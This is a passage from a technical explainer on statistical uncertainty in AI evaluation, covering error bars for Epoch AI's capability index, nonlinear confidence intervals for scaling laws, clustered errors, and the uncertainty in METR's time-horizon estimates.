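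Ho and colleagues removed the ambiguity by anchoring the scale to WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. They set its slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0, which leaves 253 of the 255 parameters free. The choice of anchor changes the standard errors but not the predicted scores. Each capability is now measured relative to WinoGrande, so its error includes any error in WinoGrande's own position. Two leading models evaluated on the same tests may therefore each have a large standard error, even though the difference between them has a much smaller one.

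Some quantities don't depend on the choice of anchor. On the fitted scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change that fraction. Ho and colleagues recommend using such jumps between familiar models to interpret the index.

Their fit also penalizes large parameter values, with a strength of 0.1. This penalty adds curvature even in the two directions that the scores can't determine. Without an anchor, inverting the penalized matrix would therefore give the free shift a finite standard error that reflected only the strength of the penalty.

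Ordinary ill-conditioning can remain even with the anchor. On a new benchmark where every model scores close to zero, a higher difficulty with a gentler slope gives nearly the same scores. Ho and colleagues found that the difficulties of the newest benchmarks were much more uncertain than those of other benchmarks, and probably too high.

### Error bars from moving one value

The error bars in the 2025 paper show how far one model's capability, or one benchmark's difficulty, can move before the fitting loss rises by 5%. They are easy to compute, but they have two problems.

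The first is that all the other parameters stay where they are. For a least-squares fit, moving parameter i alone by δ raises the sum of squares by δ² times the i-th diagonal entry of J'J. The corresponding standard error is

conditional: σ / √(J'J)ᵢᵢ

whereas the ordinary one, which allows for errors in the other parameters, is

marginal: σ √((J'J)⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

In the five-run example, the standard error of E is 0.01/√5 = 0.0045 if conditional and 0.0152 if marginal. The conditional error would be right only if the laboratory already knew A and α. The parameter values that fit about equally well form an ellipsoid. The marginal interval is the ellipsoid's projection onto the E axis, and the conditional interval is a slice through its centre parallel to that axis, so the conditional interval is never wider. For a capability index, using the conditional error means assuming that the difficulty and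 slope of every benchmark are known, although they had to be estimated from the same scores.

The second problem is that a 5% rise doesn't correspond to any fixed level of confidence. One conditional standard error raises the sum of squares by s², and the whole sum is s²(n − p). A 5% rise therefore equals

√(0.05 (n − p))

conditional standard errors. With 1,324 scores and 253 free parameters, this is √53.6, or about 7.3. With five runs and three parameters it would be 0.3. The same rule gives very wide bars for a large dataset and very narrow ones for a small dataset. The figure for the index assumes that the loss is a plain sum of squares, so the penalty makes it approximate.

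The two problems work in opposite directions. The bar would match a 95% interval only for a parameter whose marginal standard error is 3.7 times its conditional one. It would be too wide if the ratio were smaller and too narrow if it were larger. The bars also can't be used reliably to compare the uncertainty of two models, because they leave out the uncertainty that comes from the benchmarks.

A better version moves one parameter and refits all the others at each step. For this dataset, the 95% interval then ends where the sum of squares has risen by only about 0.36%. Allowing every parameter to move can reveal far more uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei constructed artificial training runs and found two scaling laws whose fitting losses were both within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the scale of the largest run, the two laws differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach a given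 loss. A search that changed one parameter at a time and held the others fixed could easily have missed the second law.

### The index's current intervals

Epoch AI has since replaced this method with a Bayesian one, which produces a probability distribution for every parameter. It uses the same formula for the expected score, now applied to 41 benchmarks, and models each observed score with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. The noise at an expected score of 90% is 60% as large as at 50%. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models with scores only on the flat parts of the curves.

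Requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to multiply to one removes the free shift and rescaling. The capabilities and difficulties have flat priors over a wide range, while the slopes and noise levels have priors whose spread the data help to set. A sampling program draws many sets of parameter values consistent with the scores and the priors. The 90% interval for an AI model runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its capability across these draws. This interval is marginal because the difficulties and slopes also vary across draws. If the statistical model is right, the capability has a 90% probability of lying within the interval.

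Correlated parameters still make the computation harder. With default settings, the sampling program needed about 12,000 draws per chain because capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated. Epoch AI now estimates the correlations in a short pilot run, so the main run needs only about 1,000 draws per chain.

The published scale has anchors too. Epoch AI converts each draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two models have no error bars because they define the scale, even though their scores were as noisy as those of other models. Every other interval describes a position relative to the anchors, whose errors most affect the models farthest from them. If the two anchors and a third model had equal and independent errors before the conversion, the third model's standard error would be about 1.7 times as large at 170 as at 150. To tell whether one model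 is ahead of another, it is better to take the difference between them in each draw than to check whether their intervals overlap.

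## Checking whether the linear approximation holds

The Jacobian method assumes that the fitted curve is linear in its parameters over the whole range of plausible values. If it is, the parameter values that fit about equally well form an ellipsoid. With a real scaling law, this set can be curved, extend further on one side than the other, or extend without limit.

Boggs and Donaldson (1989), in *The Computation and Use of the Asymptotic Covariance Matrix*, give both versions of the region. The linear one contains every θ for which

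(θ − θ̂)' J'J (θ − θ̂) ≤ p s² F

and the likelihood region uses the actual sum of squares instead:

S(θ) − S(θ̂) ≤ p s² F

For a 95% region, F is the 95th percentile of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. *Nonlinear Regression Analysis* (2024) notes that the two regions are identical for a linear model and converge for other models as the amount of data increases.

The five-run example shows the difference if the noise rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Suppose the laboratory knows the noise level and the five losses lie exactly on the curve. The Jacobian interval for the floor E is then 1.851 to 2.149. At the lower end, the linear approximation puts A at 1.130 and α at 0.187, and predicts that the sum of squares rises by 0.0096. At those values it actually rises by 0.0155. But with E still at 1.851, changing A to 1.127 and α to 0.214 reduces the rise to 0.0058. The plausible region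 has curved away from the ellipsoid, and a floor of 1.851 fits the data better than the linear approximation predicts.

### Two kinds of curvature

Bates and Watts separated two causes of this bending in 1980. The n measured losses can be treated as a single point in n-dimensional space. As the parameters vary, the fitted values trace out a surface in that space, and the least-squares fit is the point on the surface closest to the measured losses. The Jacobian approximation replaces the surface with its tangent plane at the fitted point.

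Intrinsic curvature is the bending of the surface itself, which depends on the formula and the input values of the runs. Parameter-effects curvature comes from how the parameters label points on the surface. The Jacobian method assumes that equal steps in a parameter are equally spaced on the tangent plane, and that the lines along which only one parameter varies are straight and parallel. Using different parameters, such as log B instead of B, can change the parameter-effects curvature but not the intrinsic curvature.

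Both measures come from the second derivatives of the fitted values. The vector of second derivatives in a parameter direction d has one part perpendicular to the tangent plane and one part within it. Dividing the length of each part by |Jd|² and multiplying by s√p gives the intrinsic and parameter-effects curvature, respectively, in that direction. The usual cutoff is 1/√F. Below it, the radius of curvature of the surface or grid line is larger than the radius of the confidence region.

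In the five-run example, with noise of 0.01, the intrinsic curvature is 0.025 and the parameter-effects curvature is 0.33 along the direction in which the data move the estimate of E most. Both are below the cutoff of 0.62. With noise of 0.05, they grow in proportion to 0.12 and 1.64, and the parameter-effects curvature exceeds the cutoff. Almost all of the nonlinearity therefore comes from how the formula is written. *A Note on Parameter-Effects Curvature* (Cook and Witmer, 1984) says that in practice the intrinsic part is usually small and the parameter-effects part large.

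They also found that the cutoff is an unreliable guide. In an experiment on turkey diets, the parameter-effects curvature was 1.14, about twice the cutoff, yet the Jacobian interval for one parameter (−9.58 to −4.67) was close to the exact interval (−9.68 to −5.06). The cutoff failed in the opposite direction for a ratio of two means whose denominator was three standard errors from zero. The curvature was 0.33, below the cutoff of 0.41, but the exact interval for the ratio was 32% longer than the Jacobian interval. A single number for the whole fit can't show which parameter is affected, or whether that parameter matters for the forecast.

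### How often Jacobian intervals contain the true value

Simulation tests the intervals more directly. The analyst picks true parameter values, generates many noisy datasets from them, computes an interval from each dataset and counts how often the interval contains the true value. According to Boggs and Donaldson, a 1987 simulation study by Donaldson and Schnabel found that linear intervals for single parameters were reasonably good in practice but that joint regions could be very inadequate. However, O'Brien and Silcox (2024) warn in *Nonlinear Regression Modelling* that nominal 95% intervals may contain the true value 75% of the time or less.

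Chen and Jennrich (1995), in *Diagnostics for Linearization Confidence Intervals in Nonlinear Regression*, simulated 1,000 fits for each of 14 models, with 40 parameters between them. For 35 of the parameters, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals was between 93.5% and 96.6%. The other five had coverage of 83% to 90%, and some of them closely resemble parameters in scaling laws:

| Formula | Parameter | Coverage |
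|---|---|---|
| a + b e^(cx) | asymptote a | 85.1% |
| a + b e^(cx) | coefficient b | 84.1% |
| a + b e^(cx) | rate c | 94.1% |
| a x^b, with x from 50 to 180 | coefficient a | 86.3% |
| a x^b, with x from 50 to 180 | exponent b | 95.2% |
| a x^b, with x from 4 to 25 | coefficient a | 95.5% |

If x is the logarithm of compute, a + b e^(cx) is the five-run formula, and a is the loss floor. In the simulation, the exponential term shrank by only about a third over the range of the data, so estimating a meant extrapolating far beyond them. The coefficient of a power law is also an extrapolation, because it is the height of the curve at x = 1. Its interval had good coverage when the data began at x = 4 and poor coverage when they began at x = 50. The intervals for the exponents had good coverage in all these cases. Jacobian intervals for floors and coefficients therefore deserve more suspicion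 than those for exponents, at least when the noise is well behaved.

Chen and Jennrich also developed a check for any one quantity, whether a parameter or a forecast. Start from the fitted values and move them a distance x in the direction that changes the quantity fastest. Refit the curve to these artificial data, and divide the change in the quantity by its new standard error per unit of noise. Call the result z. If the approximation holds, plotting z against x gives a straight line with a slope of 1. One refit with a small x is enough for a rough index of the bend:

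γ ≈ 2σ (z − x) / x²

If the noise level is known, the estimated coverage of a 95% interval is the probability that u + γu²/2 lies between −1.96 and 1.96, where u is a standard normal variable. In 39 of the 40 cases, a version of this estimate that also allows for uncertainty in s was within about 2.2 simulation standard errors of the coverage that Chen and Jennrich observed.

For E in the five-run example, γ is 0.05 with noise of 0.01, 0.27 with noise of 0.05 and 0.81 with noise of 0.15. The estimated coverages are 95.0%, 94.6% and 90%, respectively. With noise of 0.05, the true floor lies below the interval in nearly all of the misses, even though coverage is close to 95%. These misses happen when the fit overestimates the floor, which also makes the standard error too small. A laboratory would then tend to underestimate how far the loss can fall.

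### Choosing the scale for an interval

The Chinchilla refit that corrected the original study's optimizer error gives a clear example of an interval on the wrong scale. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated B, the coefficient of the data penalty, at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. Going 1.96 standard errors each way gives

−449 to 4,620

which can't be right, because a negative B would mean that more data makes the model worse. The delta method puts the standard error of log B at 1,293/2,085 = 0.62. An interval for log B, with its ends converted back, is

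roughly 620 to 7,030

Both intervals use the same estimate and standard error. The second also extends further above the estimate than below it, as it should, because B can't fall below zero but could be several times the estimate. The corresponding coefficient for network size, A, is estimated at 482 with a standard error of 125. The choice of scale matters less for A, whose interval is 238 to 726 on the original scale and 290 to 800 on the log scale.

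Making the interval symmetric around log B and then converting its ends back to B improves it. Fitting log B is not enough by itself because, as Chen and Jennrich point out, the linear interval for a given quantity is the same however the model is written. If software fits log B and then uses the delta method to get a standard error for B, the interval will again start at −449.

In their simulations, they fitted the same growth curve in both forms. The interval for a parameter of 49,577 had 83.2% coverage. When they fitted that parameter's logarithm, 10.81, instead, coverage rose to 95.7%.

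B is so uncertain because it is the penalty for a dataset of one token, while the Chinchilla runs used billions. At 50 billion tokens, for example, the penalty is B/D^β with log D = 24.6. Even if that penalty were known exactly, an error of 0.02 in β would shift log B by 0.49, which accounts for most of log B's standard error of 0.62. Reporting the penalty at a dataset size within the range of the runs is usually more informative. Mlodozeniec and Frei's search algorithm uses a coefficient of this sort, C = A x₀^(−α), where x₀ is the smallest value in the data.

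Another option is to use predicted values as the parameters. For a curve with three parameters, these could be the losses it predicts at three amounts of compute. Cook and Witmer describe an example by Bates and Watts in which the linear and exact regions for a two-parameter model of enzyme reactions differed drastically under the original parameters but were close together after this change.

Taking the logarithm of a quantity doesn't always make its uncertainty symmetric. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon extends down from the estimate by a factor of 2.3 and up by a factor of 5.5, and changing the scale can't make up for the lack of long tasks in METR's suite.

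### Profile likelihood

Profile likelihood avoids having to find a good scale, because it uses the actual sum of squares. For one parameter, the procedure is:

1. Fit the whole curve and record the minimum sum of squares, S(θ̂).
2. Fix the parameter at a value near its estimate.
3. Refit all the other parameters and record the new sum of squares, S̃.
4. Repeat for values further away in each direction.
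5. Keep every value for which S̃ − S(θ̂) ≤ s² F, where F is the 95th percentile with 1 and n − p degrees of freedom.

If the noise variance σ² is known, the limit is 3.84σ², from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For maximum-likelihood fits, such as METR's success curves, the interval contains the values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. The 1.92 limit applies to independent, unweighted attempts.

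The interval ends at the two points where S̃ crosses the limit, so a root-finder can locate them without a fine grid. In *On Nonlinear Regression for Trends in Split-Belt Treadmill Training*, the root-finder searches between the estimate and each of the parameter's bounds, and extends the range if it finds no crossing. If even a wide search finds no crossing, the interval may have no end on that side, so software should report the failure instead of returning the bound as the endpoint.

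For scaling laws, much of the refitting is easy. In the five-run formula, profiling E requires searching only over α, because regression gives the best A for each α. But a refit that doesn't reach its minimum makes S̃ too large and the interval too narrow.

These are the 95% intervals for the floor E in the five-run example, assuming known noise, losses exactly on the curve and a positive α:

| Noise | Jacobian interval | Profile interval |
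|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.970 to 2.030 | 1.969 to 2.028 |
| 0.05 | 1.85 to 2.15 | 1.79 to 2.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.55 to 2.45 | no lower limit, up to 2.28 |

At the original noise level, the Jacobian interval is as good as the profile interval, and both methods give 0.276 to 0.327 for α. When the noise is five times as large, the profile interval moves down, as expected from the index γ. With noise of 0.15, it has no lower bound. As E falls and α approaches zero, the curve turns into a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and the best such line has a sum of squares of only 0.075. This is below the limit of 3.84σ² once the noise exceeds about 0.14, so a loss that keeps falling at a steady rate is consistent with the data. The unbounded intervals from Fieller's method have a similar cause. The Jacobian interval is finite here because it relies only on the slope of the curve near the best fit.

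A plot shows this failure at a glance. For each fixed value of the parameter, calculate

t = ± √((S̃ − S(θ̂)) / s²)

with a minus sign below the estimate and a plus sign above it. If the linear approximation holds, t rises in a straight line with a slope of one over the standard error. A bend means that the true interval is lopsided, and the points where t crosses the two multipliers, −1.96 and 1.96 for known noise, give its ends. If the line levels off before it reaches a multiplier, the interval has no end on that side. With noise of 0.15, the plot for E levels off at −1.83.

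The same method works for a forecast if the formula contains the forecast as a parameter. For the loss Y at a target compute X, the five-run formula becomes

L = Y + A (x^(−α) − X^(−α))

Profiling Y then gives a confidence interval for the curve at X. It doesn't include the noise of a new run.

Boggs and Donaldson consider likelihood intervals fairly accurate but note that the intervals take more computing, can be unbounded or consist of separate pieces, and are hard to summarize in a publication. The extra computing is rarely a problem for a scaling law with five parameters. iTOUGH2's *Manual Page for Command >>> LINEARITY* (2019) describes a compromise that needs less computing, which keeps the shape and orientation of the Jacobian ellipsoid and adjusts only its size. This would help if the ellipsoid were too small in every direction, but it can't match a curved confidence region.

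The true coverage of likelihood regions is generally unknown for small samples, although people often call these regions exact. *Non-Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Separable Nonlinear Models* (Szentpéteri, Kovács and Csáji, 2026) offers joint regions with exact coverage at any sample size. Its methods apply random changes, such as flipping signs, and rank the original result among the altered ones. The noise must have a suitable symmetry but need not be normal. The methods apply to any formula that becomes linear once some parameters are fixed, including the Chinchilla formula. The paper's two examples are a signal-processing filter and a sum of bell curves, so the methods' usefulness for scaling laws is untested.

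### Near-optimal fits that disagree about large runs

A profile examines one quantity at a time. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined how far forecasts could differ across the whole set of good fits. They started from their standard Chinchilla fits to the four published sets of training runs and searched for other parameter values that fitted the data at least as well. They then picked those with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest training compute, for models trained on 20 tokens per weight.

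The compute required to reach the same loss differed between the two extreme fits by a factor of 14 to 146 across the four datasets. The search for the extremes was local, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

Some of the disagreement comes from imperfect optimization, and the rest comes from ambiguity in the data, which no optimizer can remove. The standard fits had losses 2% to 180% above the minimum fitting loss, and the worse a standard fit is, the more alternatives count as "at least as good". A better optimizer would therefore reduce the disagreement, and the ranges did generally narrow when Mlodozeniec and Frei used more starting points.

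In Mlodozeniec and Frei's synthetic example, the two laws differed 75-fold in compute even though both were within 1% of the minimum. They adapted their box-splitting search to find the highest loss that any fit within a chosen tolerance could predict at the target scale. At each step, the search examines the box that could give the highest prediction, and it stops when every fit in that box is within the tolerance. A similar search finds the lowest prediction.

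Computing each end of the range took less than a minute for the three-parameter law in this example. Reaching usefully tight tolerances for the five-parameter laws would have taken more computing power than the researchers had available, so the ranges for the published runs came from a local search.

A set of near-optimal fits is not a confidence region, because someone chose the tolerance without reference to the noise. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that their analysis treats each run's loss as fixed and doesn't allow for how it would change with another random seed. But the tolerance can be compared with the one that a confidence region would use. For squared errors, a joint 95% region admits a relative rise in the sum of squares of up to

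p F / (n − p)

With 240 runs and five parameters, F is about 2.25 and the permitted rise is 4.8%. A fit 2% above the minimum is well inside the joint region for the five parameters, so this much data would not rule it out. An excess of 180% is far outside the region and would be permitted only with about 14 runs or fewer, so a range based on such a fit probably includes many laws that the data contradict.

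The 1% tolerance in the synthetic example is strict by comparison. For a single forecast, F has one degree of freedom instead of p, and a 95% interval allows a rise of more than 1% unless there are nearly 400 runs. With 20 runs and three parameters, it allows 26%. A loose tolerance therefore doesn't explain the 75-fold range, but the researchers built the dataset to show the effect. The range would also look smaller in loss than in compute, because the curves are almost flat so far beyond the data.

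These percentages are only a rough guide for the Huber loss that Mlodozeniec and Frei minimized, which is closer to a sum of absolute residuals. If the noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal and naturally suits absolute residuals, the joint region for 240 runs would allow a rise of about 2.3% instead of 4.8%, so an excess of 2% would be close to the limit.

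To separate the two problems, a forecaster can first improve the fit until different optimizers agree on the minimum, then set the tolerance from the noise and the number of runs, and only then look for the highest and lowest forecasts within that tolerance. If the range is still wide, more restarts won't help, but runs at a larger scale or with lower noise might.

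## Allowing for errors that are not independent

J'J is a sum over the rows of the Jacobian, so the covariance formula treats every row as new information. Repeating each row m times divides the standard errors by √m, even if the repeats add no information. In the five-run example, entering each loss four times would halve the standard error of α, as if each model had been trained four times. If the software also estimated the noise from the residuals, the copies would raise the degrees of freedom from 2 to 17, and the 95% interval for α would shrink to about a sixth of its correct width.

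AI datasets rarely contain exact copies, but they often contain observations whose errors partly coincide. Statisticians call a group of such observations a cluster.

| Data | What the errors have in common | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts at one task | How hard this task is for this model, compared with others of its length | Task |
| Similar tasks | A skill that helps with all of them | Task family |
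| Checkpoints (saved stages) of one training run | The random seed and the order of the data | Run |
| Models from one developer | Training methods and data | Developer |
| Many models scored on the same tasks | Mistakes in the tasks, their scoring or their recorded lengths | Task, across all models |

Treating checkpoints as independent can greatly overstate how much information a dataset contains. Suppose the residuals of neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, which fades steadily with distance. A hundred checkpoints then determine the average loss about as well as six independent measurements. The effective number may be even lower, because an unlucky seed can affect the whole run.

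### Effective sample size

Suppose a model attempts each task m times, and the residuals of any two attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ. The true variance of the estimates is then larger than the independent formula gives by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. With 230 tasks, 8 attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5, it is 4.5. The 1,840 attempts are worth about 409 independent ones, and the naive standard errors are too small by a factor of √4.5, or 2.1. This applies to both the time horizon and the slope, because attempts at one task have the same task length and therefore identical rows in J.

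More attempts at the same tasks would barely help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 460 independent attempts. Spreading the original 1,840 attempts over 460 tasks, with four attempts at each, would be equivalent to 736 independent attempts.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. GPT-5 passed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every attempt at another third. If its chances of success were exactly 100% and 0% on those tasks and 50% on the rest, the correlation between attempts at the same task would be about 0.67. The same pattern appears across METR's data, where results are unanimous for 83% of model-task pairs. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the share would be about 60% if attempts were independent.

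Similar tasks reduce the effective number of attempts further. Suppose the 230 tasks belong to 80 families of equal size, and attempts at different tasks in one family have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect rises to 7.5, leaving about 245 effective attempts. Families of unequal size would usually raise the design effect more.

### Clustered covariance, resampling and random effects

One remedy changes G, the middle of the sandwich formula H⁻¹GH⁻¹. Instead of squaring each observation's gradient separately, it first adds up the gradients within each cluster:

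G = U₁U₁' + U₂U₂' + … + U_KU_K'

Here U_k is the sum of the gradients uᵢ in cluster k, and K is the number of clusters. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and the curve has a slope of 1 and gives each attempt a 50% chance of success. Each attempt's gradient for log h then has magnitude 0.5, so the squares of the eight gradients always add up to 2. The square of their sum is 16 if the model passes all eight attempts and 0 if it passes four. If the attempts have a correlation of 0.5, the square of the sum averages 9 per task, which is 4.5 times the value for independent attempts.

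Clustered standard errors need many clusters. At the minimum, the gradients of the whole dataset add up to zero, so with a single cluster G is zero and so is every standard error. For the same reason, the five-parameter Chinchilla formula needs at least six clusters, or some combination of its parameters will appear to have no error. With somewhat more clusters, the standard errors still tend to be too small. The usual adjustments multiply G by K/(K − 1) and take the interval's multiplier from the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For five clusters, that multiplier is 2.78.

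A hierarchical bootstrap resamples the data level by level:

1. Draw as many families as there are in the dataset, with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts with replacement.
4. Refit the curve and record the estimates.
5. Repeat many times and read the intervals from the spread.

Drawing whole families keeps related errors together. A bootstrap that draws individual attempts from the 1,840 would wrongly treat them as independent, as the naive formula does. With only five families, there are 126 different sets to draw at the top level, and the standard errors are about 11% too small.

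With many families, the hierarchical bootstrap instead overstates the uncertainty. The differences between families already include some luck in their tasks and attempts, and resampling the tasks and attempts adds that luck a second time. In the invented case with 80 families, this makes the standard error of the average success rate about 15% too large. Treating the attempts as independent causes a much larger error.

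Random effects build the dependence into the statistical model. Each task and family gets its own shift in difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the fit estimates. Nguyen and Fithian use both kinds of shift and also let the probability of success vary around the value that the difficulty predicts, so that repeated attempts stay correlated. The fit then gives less weight to a pair of AI model and task with many attempts, because the extra attempts are partly redundant.

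When a model includes difficulty shifts, its slope describes a typical task, and the curve for the average success rate across tasks is flatter. Suppose the slope is 1 and the shifts have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon for a typical task, but only about an eighth for the average curve. METR's time horizons describe the average, so an analyst has to average over the shifts before calculating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian do.

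Having few clusters is a problem here too. With five families, the estimated spread of the family shifts has an error of roughly 35%. The estimate can also be zero, and the fit then treats errors within a family as independent.

### METR's time-horizon intervals

METR fits its logistic curve separately for each AI model, using about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks. The model usually attempts each task six to eight times. Each task enters the log-likelihood once, as a success rate, weighted by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 20 tasks therefore has about 4.5 times the influence of a single-task family, instead of 20 times. Removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

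METR's intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts, which recomputes the weights for each resample. The bootstrap accounted for most of the roughly 300,000 logistic fits in the original analysis. The intervals often extend from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 release that enlarged the suite, shows which new tasks help. These are the 50% horizons and 95% intervals in minutes:

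| Model | Earlier suite, 170 tasks | Enlarged suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

On a logarithmic scale, the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed by 40%, while the other two hardly changed. By the square-root rule, 34% more tasks should narrow an interval by 14%. But the number of tasks of eight hours or more grew 2.2-fold, which would narrow it by 33% if only those tasks mattered. For a model near the long end of the suite, the number of long tasks is a better guide to precision than the total number of tasks.

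There can be very few tasks near a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed none of the six tasks between two and four hours. The textbook interval for a proportion, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width here, which can't be right. An exact binomial interval runs from 0 to 46% if the six tasks are independent. But most of them came from cybersecurity contests, and if the six carry only as much information as two independent tasks, the upper end is 84%.

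Nguyen and Fithian's plots of observed success rates use the same textbook formula for their error bars, with n as the number of attempts. Those bars are probably too short, given the correlation the paper documents. Its comparisons between statistical models use the 79 task families as the unit, which is safer.

Measuring high reliability takes far more tasks than measuring lower reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. This is consistent with the fact that if a model passes 300 independent tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound would not hold for 300 variants of a few tasks, because their results would not be independent.

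A handful of related tasks can also change a frontier estimate substantially. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates between 86% and 100%. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the tasks, and notes that the model is generally strong at optimization problems like these. Resampling by family accounts for such a shared strength only if the tasks that depend on it are labeled as one family.

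By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's capability measurements. The update adds tasks that should take humans far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, AI models designed new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Human scoring creates another kind of cluster, because a strict or lenient scorer affects every result they mark.

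### Levels, comparisons and trends

Some errors affect every model's horizon at once. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, all the horizons will be too long. Write the error in the logarithm of model j's horizon as

c + eⱼ

where c is common to all models and eⱼ is specific to one. If the specific errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of a single horizon is Var(c) + Var(e), while the variance of the difference between two models is 2Var(e). The common error cancels.

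If each model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.7, the ratio of their horizons is uncertain by a factor of 1.7. Treating the errors as independent would give a factor of 2.7. METR similarly finds that error bars for comparisons between models are a bit smaller than those for single horizons, but still too large for a 10% lead to be meaningful.

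To get this benefit, the bootstrap must use the same resampled tasks for both models and take the difference each time. METR's published intervals come from resampling separately for each model, which is fine for a single horizon but discards the information needed to compare two models.

A paired test, which compares two scores task by task, can detect a difference even when the separate intervals overlap heavily. METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks with its old testing software, Vivaria, and its new software, Inspect. The estimated horizons were 9.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.1) with Vivaria and 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4) with Inspect, but GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria in a paired test. The intervals are wide mostly because of which tasks are in the suite, and the tasks were the same in both runs.

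For a growth trend, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length does change the slope. If the recorded lengths were right for short tasks but twice the true value for the longest ones, one of the apparent doublings in horizon would be false. Over a year with four apparent doublings, the true doubling time would then be a third longer than it appears. Over a longer period with 11 apparent doublings, it would be only 10% longer. METR timed humans on just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so this error is a greater risk for claims about recent acceleration than for the long-run trend.

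The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days (129 to 211) with the original task suite to 131 days (107 to 161) with the enlarged one, though the set of models also changed somewhat. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The new doubling time is inside the old interval, but METR points out that the interval is for an entirely new draw of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap substantially. A shift of this size is therefore more surprising than the interval suggests. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap can't account for that difference, because it only redraws tasks already in the suite.

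### Noise in task lengths

Ordinary least squares and logistic regression both treat the horizontal variable as exact. If the recorded value is the true value plus independent noise, a straight-line fit gives a slope that is too shallow on average, by a factor of

Var(x) / (Var(x) + τ²)

where x is the true value and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. More attempts by AI models don't help, because every attempt at a task uses the same wrong length.

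By METR's noise estimates, τ is 0.78 on the natural-log scale for one timed human attempt, 0.78/√n for the average of n attempts, and 1.05 for a researcher's guess. This noise is small compared with the suite's range of task lengths, from one second to more than 20 hours. It matters more for the longest tasks, because very long recorded times are disproportionately likely to be too high. If true lengths follow a normal distribution on the log scale, with a median of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 2.5, a task with a guessed length of 16 hours would typically take about eight.

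METR expects noisy task lengths to make the 50% horizons of the strongest models too long. The noise also flattens the success curve, which tends to make 80% horizons too short. As a simple check, METR capped every task length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. It adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extends that relationship backwards to zero noise. METR generated 200 datasets for each level of added noise λ, where λ = 1 adds as much variance as the lengths already contain, and fitted

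horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

Setting λ to −1 gives the corrected horizon. For Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The correction had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. When METR required all models to share one slope, the correction for Opus 4.6 was only 6%, but the corrected 50% horizon was similar, at 7 hours 51 minutes.

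The correction is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as METR thinks is already present raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 by between 0% and 150%, and METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The correction also depends on the shape of the extrapolation. For example, if the noise variance in a straight-line fit is half the variance of the true values, the fitted slope is 67% of the true one. Doubling the noise variance lowers it to 50%. An exponential through those two points extrapolates to 89% at zero noise, so it removes only about two-thirds of the bias.

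Correcting other problems with the human times would lengthen the horizons instead. METR leaves out failed human attempts, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed in these tests, but they did not consider whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the estimate.

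## Allowing for a curve of the wrong shape

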